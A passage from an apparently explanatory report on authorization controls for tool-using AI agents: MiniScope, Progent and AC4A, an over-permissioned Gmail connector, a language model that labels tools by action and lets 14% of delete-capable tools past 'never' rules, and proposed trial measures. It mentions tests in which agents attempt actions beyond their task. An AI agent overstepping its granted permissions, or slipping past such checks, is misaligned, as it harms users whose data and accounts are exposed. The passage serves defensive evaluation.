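These checks added 1–6% to the time a task took. Zhu and colleagues also used the method to examine ChatGPT's and Claude's connections to other services and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra access included changing and deleting mail, although the product was advertised as only reading it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

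The smallest set of permissions may still be too broad or otherwise wrong for the user. MiniScope cannot make permissions narrower than the service's own scopes, so permission to read Gmail would include the doctor's letter. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether there is only one smallest set. If two sets tied, a user might care a great deal which one the software chose.

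None of the three systems could enforce the whole train screen alone. Progent could apply the €60 cap, AC4A could hide every day except Thursday, and MiniScope could end access with the session. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 proposals they reviewed fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer to the same call. They do not count AC4A's enforcement as deterministic because the functions that apps supply could use AI.

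A provider would also have to add such checks to today's agent software. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each tool call is authorized.

### Letting a model sort the tools

The four plain-language rules depend on another piece of software. "Never delete anything" works only if the checkpoint can identify which tools delete things, and tool names often don't make this clear.

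Yan tested a language model that sorts tools by the actions they can take, drawing on 538 tools from 36 servers. Three people independently labeled 120 of these tools, which Yan had chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. The model saw each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model identified the main action correctly 90% of the time, but the complete set of actions only 69% of the time. The complete set matters because a tool that mainly edits files may also delete them.

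Simpler methods did worse than the model. Across all 120 tools, the model produced the complete set for 73%, compared with 43% for matching keywords such as "delete" and 17% for broad categories modeled on OAuth scopes.

Because of the model's mistakes, 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped got past it. The program refers tools with low confidence scores to the user, but only 3 of the 120 tools scored low enough. If an agent had ten tools that could delete things, and each independently had a 14% chance of getting past the rule, the chance that at least one would get past is about 78% (1 − 0.86¹⁰). The true figure may well be lower with everyday tools, since Yan deliberately included hard ones. It could be higher with tools whose makers write misleading descriptions, which Yan did not test.

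A model can still suggest categories, but a person should check the label on any tool that can pay, send, delete or open private data before a "never" rule relies on it. The checkpoint should also look at the details of each call, which Yan's program does not do.

### How to tell whether the flow works

Researchers have tested parts of this flow, but the whole flow would need its own trial. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating such limits. It recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, the burden on users, delays and the quality of records, as well as the attacks a system prevents. A provider could start with five measures for a consent flow.

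| Measure | Test | Figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Ask people what a setting lets the agent do | 3% of the Android users Felt and colleagues surveyed answered all three questions correctly |
| Overreach blocked | Have the agent attempt actions beyond the task | 60% when Yan's participants decided whether to allow or refuse each action |
| Needed actions completed | Count the required actions that go through | 94% when Yan's participants decided on each action and 97% with an automated reviewer |
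| Prompts per task | Count every decision, including those during setup | Four in the train booking above |
| Time to revoke | Time how long it takes until the agent's next attempt fails | Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke folder access inside Claude Cowork |

Comprehension questions should be about consequences. "Could this setting let the assistant send your address to a buyer?" would have been a useful question for Robb, who would probably have answered "Do you understand this setting?" with a confident "yes". The provider should ask before launch and again after a month, when people may have forgotten what they switched on.

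The trial should report both how much overreach was blocked and how many needed actions were completed, because an agent that does nothing never overreaches. Yan reports the two results together for this reason and does not merge them into one score. The trial should also hide a rare bad request among many good ones, as Anthropic's study did. A short demonstration in which every third action is suspicious would make almost any flow look better than it is.

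Counting prompts shows whether the flow is tolerable, but a provider could reach zero prompts by approving everything. The trial should therefore compare designs that block similar amounts of overreach.

Time to revoke includes both the time a person takes to find the control and the time the software takes to act on it. A realistic test would have the user use their phone to revoke the agent's access to a mailbox while the agent is working on a computer at home. The tester would then reopen an old session and ask the agent to read that mailbox again.
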